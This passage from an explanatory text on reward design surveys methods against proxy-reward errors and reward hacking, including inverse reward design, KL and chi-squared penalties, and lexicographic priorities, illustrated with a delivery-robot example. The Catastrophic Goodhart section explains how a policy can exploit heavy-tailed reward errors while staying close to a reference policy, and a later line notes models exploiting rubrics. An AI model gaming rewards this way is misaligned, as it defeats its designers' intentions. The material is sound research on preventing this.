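The adversary's answer also helps choose the next question for the designer. Regan and Boutilier's program starts with a lower and an upper limit on the reward for each action in each state. It picks one of these rewards, asks the designer whether it is above the middle of its range, and keeps the half that matches the answer. To choose which reward to ask about, the program multiplies the width of each range by how often the current policy or the adversary's policy would collect that reward, and picks the largest result. A reward that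 neither policy collects can stay uncertain. On the robot's map, the program would ask whether c is above 60. If the designer says yes, F is certainly best. Otherwise c is between 20 and 60, and B can lose at most 0.6 minutes.

In 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, the program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. When questioning ended, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. A simpler program whose questions always targeted the widest range cut the total to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards, regret was almost zero after 200 questions. The questions had covered only 12% of the rewards, compared with 68% for a version based on maximin.

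A simulated user answered every question correctly, which real people would not do. The questions also ask about the reward for a single step. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that people may confuse this with the value of what the step leads to. Comparisons of whole trips, like those used earlier to infer weights, would avoid some of that confusion.

Computing time also limits the exact method, which was practical only for small problems, although an approximation had an average error well under 10%. In a later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, the same researchers describe the problem as theoretically intractable. Their *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* adapts the approach to rewards that are sums of separate terms, which is closer to what a designer with a list of weighted features needs.

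### Treating the written weights as evidence

The range for c can also come from a weight the designer has already written. Suppose the designer wrote 30 before the footpath opened. On the map at that time, 30 and 90 both send the robot along B. The 30 is therefore good evidence that the designer wanted B rather than A or C, but weak evidence about whether they would want B or F.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this reasoning into a method. They assume that designers tend to write weights that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. If w\* is the list of true weights, ŵ the written one and M the environment the designer was thinking of, then

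$$P(\hat w\mid w^*,M)\propto\exp\!\big(\beta\,w^*\cdot\hat\mu\big).$$

Here μ̂ is the list of feature expectations that a robot trained on ŵ would have in M, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w\*.

In the table, the designer could write 10, 30 or 150, which send the robot along A, B and C respectively. Five values of the true c are equally likely beforehand, and β is 1 per minute.

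| True c | Chance of writing 30 | Probability after seeing 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 4% |
| 30 | 88% | 33% |
| 50 | 98% | 36% |
| 90 | 69% | 26% |
| 150 | 2% | 1% |

A true c of 50 comes out slightly more likely than 30, the number the designer wrote. If c is really 30, route A is only two minutes worse than B, so a careless designer could easily have written a number that leads to A. If c is 50, route A is six minutes worse, so a designer is less likely to make that mistake.

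The average c in the last column is about 53, so a robot that maximised expected reward would switch to F by a narrow margin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty in the weights. Their robot instead draws a sample of plausible weights and picks the path with the best worst-case reward. Under this rule, called maximin, adding the same constant to a feature everywhere can change which path the robot picks, so the researchers had to choose a reference point for each feature. The average feature values from the training environment worked best. Minimax regret does not have this problem, because a constant that affects every path equally cancels out.

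#### Lava and disagreeing sensors

"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in a small grid called Lavaland, where the designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer considers only dirt and grass, but the test maps are 5% lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through the lava because nothing in the reward discourages it. A robot that uses inverse reward design infers that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written weight on lava is no evidence of what the designer wants. It then plans for the worst case, so it avoids the lava.

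In a second version, two sensors identify the terrain. Their readings always match in training, but in the test one sensor classifies some lava cells as target and the other classifies them as grass. Training gives no evidence that either sensor is more reliable, so the robot heads for a target that both sensors identify. The method reduced the share of runs that entered lava or the deceptive cells. It also helped when the robot had only a 50-number observation of each cell and no feature for lava. However, every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target.

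The delivery robot would benefit only if it had a second source of information, such as a microphone that picked up children's voices. If noise levels matched the near-miss counts on A, B and C, weights on either signal would fit the designer's choice of B. A cautious robot would then avoid D, where the two signals don't match.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method can't be expected to work unless the rewards it considers include a reasonable approximation of the true one. If the map described each cell only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would be close enough. The robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, for the same reason that it avoids lava. The experiments used proxies that the researchers generated. The formula also treats a designer's errors as random, but a real designer might consistently underrate safety.

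In later methods, designers provide more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets them write a separate reward for each environment and treats each as independent evidence about a single true reward. A c written for the original map suggests that the true c is between 20 and 100. If the designer also writes a c that sends the robot along F on a map with only B and F, the two together narrow the range to 50 to 100. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a starting probability for each possible true reward and a practical way to update it, so the true reward needn't be a weighted sum.

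### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

A simpler idea is to trust a reward less when there are signs that it may be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combined two such signs. One is disagreement among several networks that estimate an action's value, and the other is disagreement among people who rate it. With μ for the average estimated value and σ_m and σ_h for the two kinds of disagreement, each action gets the score

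$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}.$$

The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest. That assumption fails on route D. After enough trips, all the networks would predict that the route takes 6 minutes, and anyone rating it from the log would agree that it has no near-misses.

Singha tested the method in small grids with a goal worth 10 points and traps worth 4 points that the designer did not want the agent to visit. Three simulated annotators supplied the ratings. In the largest grid, the agent visited traps 274 times in its last 100 episodes, 93.6% fewer than the roughly 4,290 visits by a standard method. But its average reward was only 1.23, far below the 10 points for reaching the goal, so it may have avoided the traps but seldom reached the goal. Another table in the paper lists 10 visits against 141 for a grid of that size, which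 makes the counts hard to interpret, though the percentage reduction is similar.

The formula also fails when values are negative, because uncertainty then raises a route's score. On the original map, the robot's values are −25 for A and −19 for B. If uncertainty about A doubles the denominator, A's score becomes −12.5 and the robot chooses A over B. The paper's proofs that the score penalises uncertainty assume positive values. A designer could make every value positive by adding a large reward for each delivery, but the size of that reward would then determine how strongly the robot avoids uncertain routes.

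### Staying close to a reference policy

Another approach accepts the proxy reward and limits how far training can move the policy. The penalty for leaving a reference policy, which can also smooth sudden changes in behaviour, is meant here to keep the agent where the proxy is still reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues, who define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy, proved how much this can guarantee:

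$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

J is the average true reward, Ĵ is the average proxy reward, and π₀ is the reference policy. σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under π₀. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from those of π₀. It is the ratio of the new visit frequency to the old one for each state and action, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

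Suppose the reference policy takes A, B and C equally often, the true c is 50 and the designer uses 40. The correlation is then about 0.88. For a robot that always takes B, χ² is 2, and the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 2.1 minutes per trip. The actual improvement is 3.3 minutes.

Now set c correctly to 50, but let the reference policy take D on one trip in a thousand. The correlation falls to 0.52, because D looks excellent to the blind sensor and is terrible. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty of

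$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

from the proxy reward. Always taking D improves the proxy by 16.3 minutes, but χ² is 999 and the penalty is 68.5. Always taking B improves it by 3.3 minutes with a penalty of 3.1. The penalised reward therefore favours B, even though the sensor is still blind.

The same penalty would keep the robot off F, because χ² is infinite for any policy that takes a route the reference policy never takes, whether that route is a safe new footpath or a playground.

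#### Which differences to penalise

The usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalising differences in the situations the policies reach instead. Small differences in actions can lead to very different situations. A robot that turns towards the playground differs from the reference policy in one action at the depot, and may then drive as the reference policy would on that route. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The researchers prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in general.

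They compared the penalties in five settings. The figures are median true rewards from five runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
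| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

For the language model, each answer counts as a single action, so penalising actions is the same as penalising states and actions. With the χ² penalty, every policy improved on its reference, but the pandemic policy still did much worse than one trained on the true reward.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose a strength this way, and computing the recommended strength requires the correlation r, which is also unknown. However, the χ² penalty on states and actions worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions alone.

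### When rare errors are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a more basic weakness in KL penalties when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward by producing rare outputs with enormous errors, while its KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero. Its true reward can remain no higher than the reference policy's.

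A model can add 10 points to its average proxy reward by producing outputs with an error of at least t on a fraction 10/t of occasions. The table shows how far this moves the model from the reference policy if the reference policy produces such errors with probability 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

| Error t | Share of outputs | KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
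| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 | 10.0 |

If the error has a heavy tail, more extreme errors lead to a smaller KL penalty because the model needs to produce them so rarely. With a light tail, extreme outputs are so improbable under the reference policy that producing them even rarely leads to a large KL penalty.

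The table also shows why this result doesn't conflict with the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their guarantee uses χ², which grows in the heavy-tailed case where KL shrinks. Applying the KL penalty to visited states instead of actions is not enough, because Kwa and colleagues show that KL has the same weakness there. But the χ² guarantee requires rewards with a finite standard deviation, which the most extreme heavy-tailed errors don't have.

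Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. The independence assumption is doubtful, though. On route D the proxy is most wrong where the true reward is worst, and the researchers expect that errors in real reward models are not independent either.

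Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts. The score distributions mostly looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for texts that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score as highly as possible. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out texts with much higher scores.

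The theorem proves that the bad policies exist, but not that training would find them. A designer can also exclude them by setting an upper limit on the reward, as in a rubric scored between 0 and 1. But a cap causes problems when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A cap also doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking, since the models that exploited their rubrics were earning bounded rewards.

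### Replacing weights with limits or priorities

A designer who would rather not assign a weight to near-misses can instead set a limit, such as at most 0.05 per trip, and have the robot minimise time within it. If the robot must choose one route, it takes F under this limit, B under a limit of 0.10 and C under a limit of 0.03, so the designer still has to choose a number. Laidlaw and colleagues make this objection to constraints in general, arguing that the difficulty moves from the reward to the constraints.

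A limit may still be easier to set than a weight, because it is in units that a regulator or a customer can discuss. But it needs careful wording, because if it applies to the average over many trips, the robot can take B once in every six trips and F on the others, which brings the average time down to 16.5 minutes.

Under a strict priority, the second goal only breaks ties on the first, so the designer doesn't have to set an exchange rate or limit. This is stricter than the all-or-nothing groups used in rubrics, where credit from one group can still make up for credit missing from another.

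Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, compared strict priorities with weighted sums. They didn't train a policy on a reward. They took policies that were already trained and adjusted their planned paths while the robot was running. If g is the cost with first priority and f the cost with second priority, each adjustment moves the path against the direction ∇f + λ∇g, where

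$$\lambda=\max\!\left(\frac{\varphi-\nabla f\cdot\nabla g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},\,0\right).$$

The number φ is the rate at which g should fall. So λ acts as a weight that the program recalculates at every adjustment, making it just large enough to protect the first goal. This protection is exact only for very small adjustments. The program then chooses among several adjusted paths, again in order of priority.

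In one test, a simulated arm had to carry a rod between six obstacles. Avoiding contact took priority over using the requested gaps. The table shows how often the arm succeeded with different weights on avoiding obstacles and different step sizes, which determine how far each adjustment moves the path.

| Method | Step size 8 | Step size 16 | Step size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 95.6% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
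| Fixed weight of 1 | 100% | 93.3% | 55.6% |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 89.4% | 77.2% | 52.8% |
| Strict priority | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |

The best fixed weight was 1 at the smallest step size and 0.1 at the largest, although the task and the goals were the same. A weight that works well may reflect the program's settings as much as what the designer wants, as it did for the practitioners whose rewards suited only one learning algorithm. The strict priority used the same setting throughout, so Jia and How didn't have to search for a weight. They don't claim that it had a significant advantage in average success, and the fixed weight did just as well at its best.

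Jia and How found a larger difference in 60 simulated deliveries, where the robot had to avoid steps it couldn't climb and, as a second priority, stay off lawns. With the strict priority, the robot succeeded on 56.0 deliveries on average and drove 2.6 metres on grass per trip. With the three best weighted sums from a small search, it succeeded on about 50 to 51 and drove 6.3 to 6.8 metres on grass. They attribute this to variation between trips. A long trip can cross far more lawn than a short one, so a weight that protects the first goal on one trip may not protect it on another. However, the robot drove about 9 metres further per trip with the strict priority.

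#### When a tiny gain outranks everything else

The main drawback of a strict priority is that the smallest gain on the first goal outranks any gain on the second, which few designers would accept once they saw it. The extra distance is a mild example. If safety comes first, the delivery robot takes C instead of F, spending 5 more minutes to avoid 0.02 near-misses. If the map also had a three-hour route with 0.019 near-misses, the robot would take that.

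Jia and How soften this by treating options as equal on the first goal if they are within a set tolerance of the best one. With a tolerance of 0.03 near-misses, the delivery robot treats C, at 0.02, and F, at 0.04, as equal and takes F because it is faster. The designer must also choose the tolerance, and, as with importance ratings, adding a route that the robot would never take can change its choice. If someone adds a three-hour route with 0.005 near-misses, the cut-off falls from 0.05 to 0.035, so F no longer qualifies and the robot switches to C.
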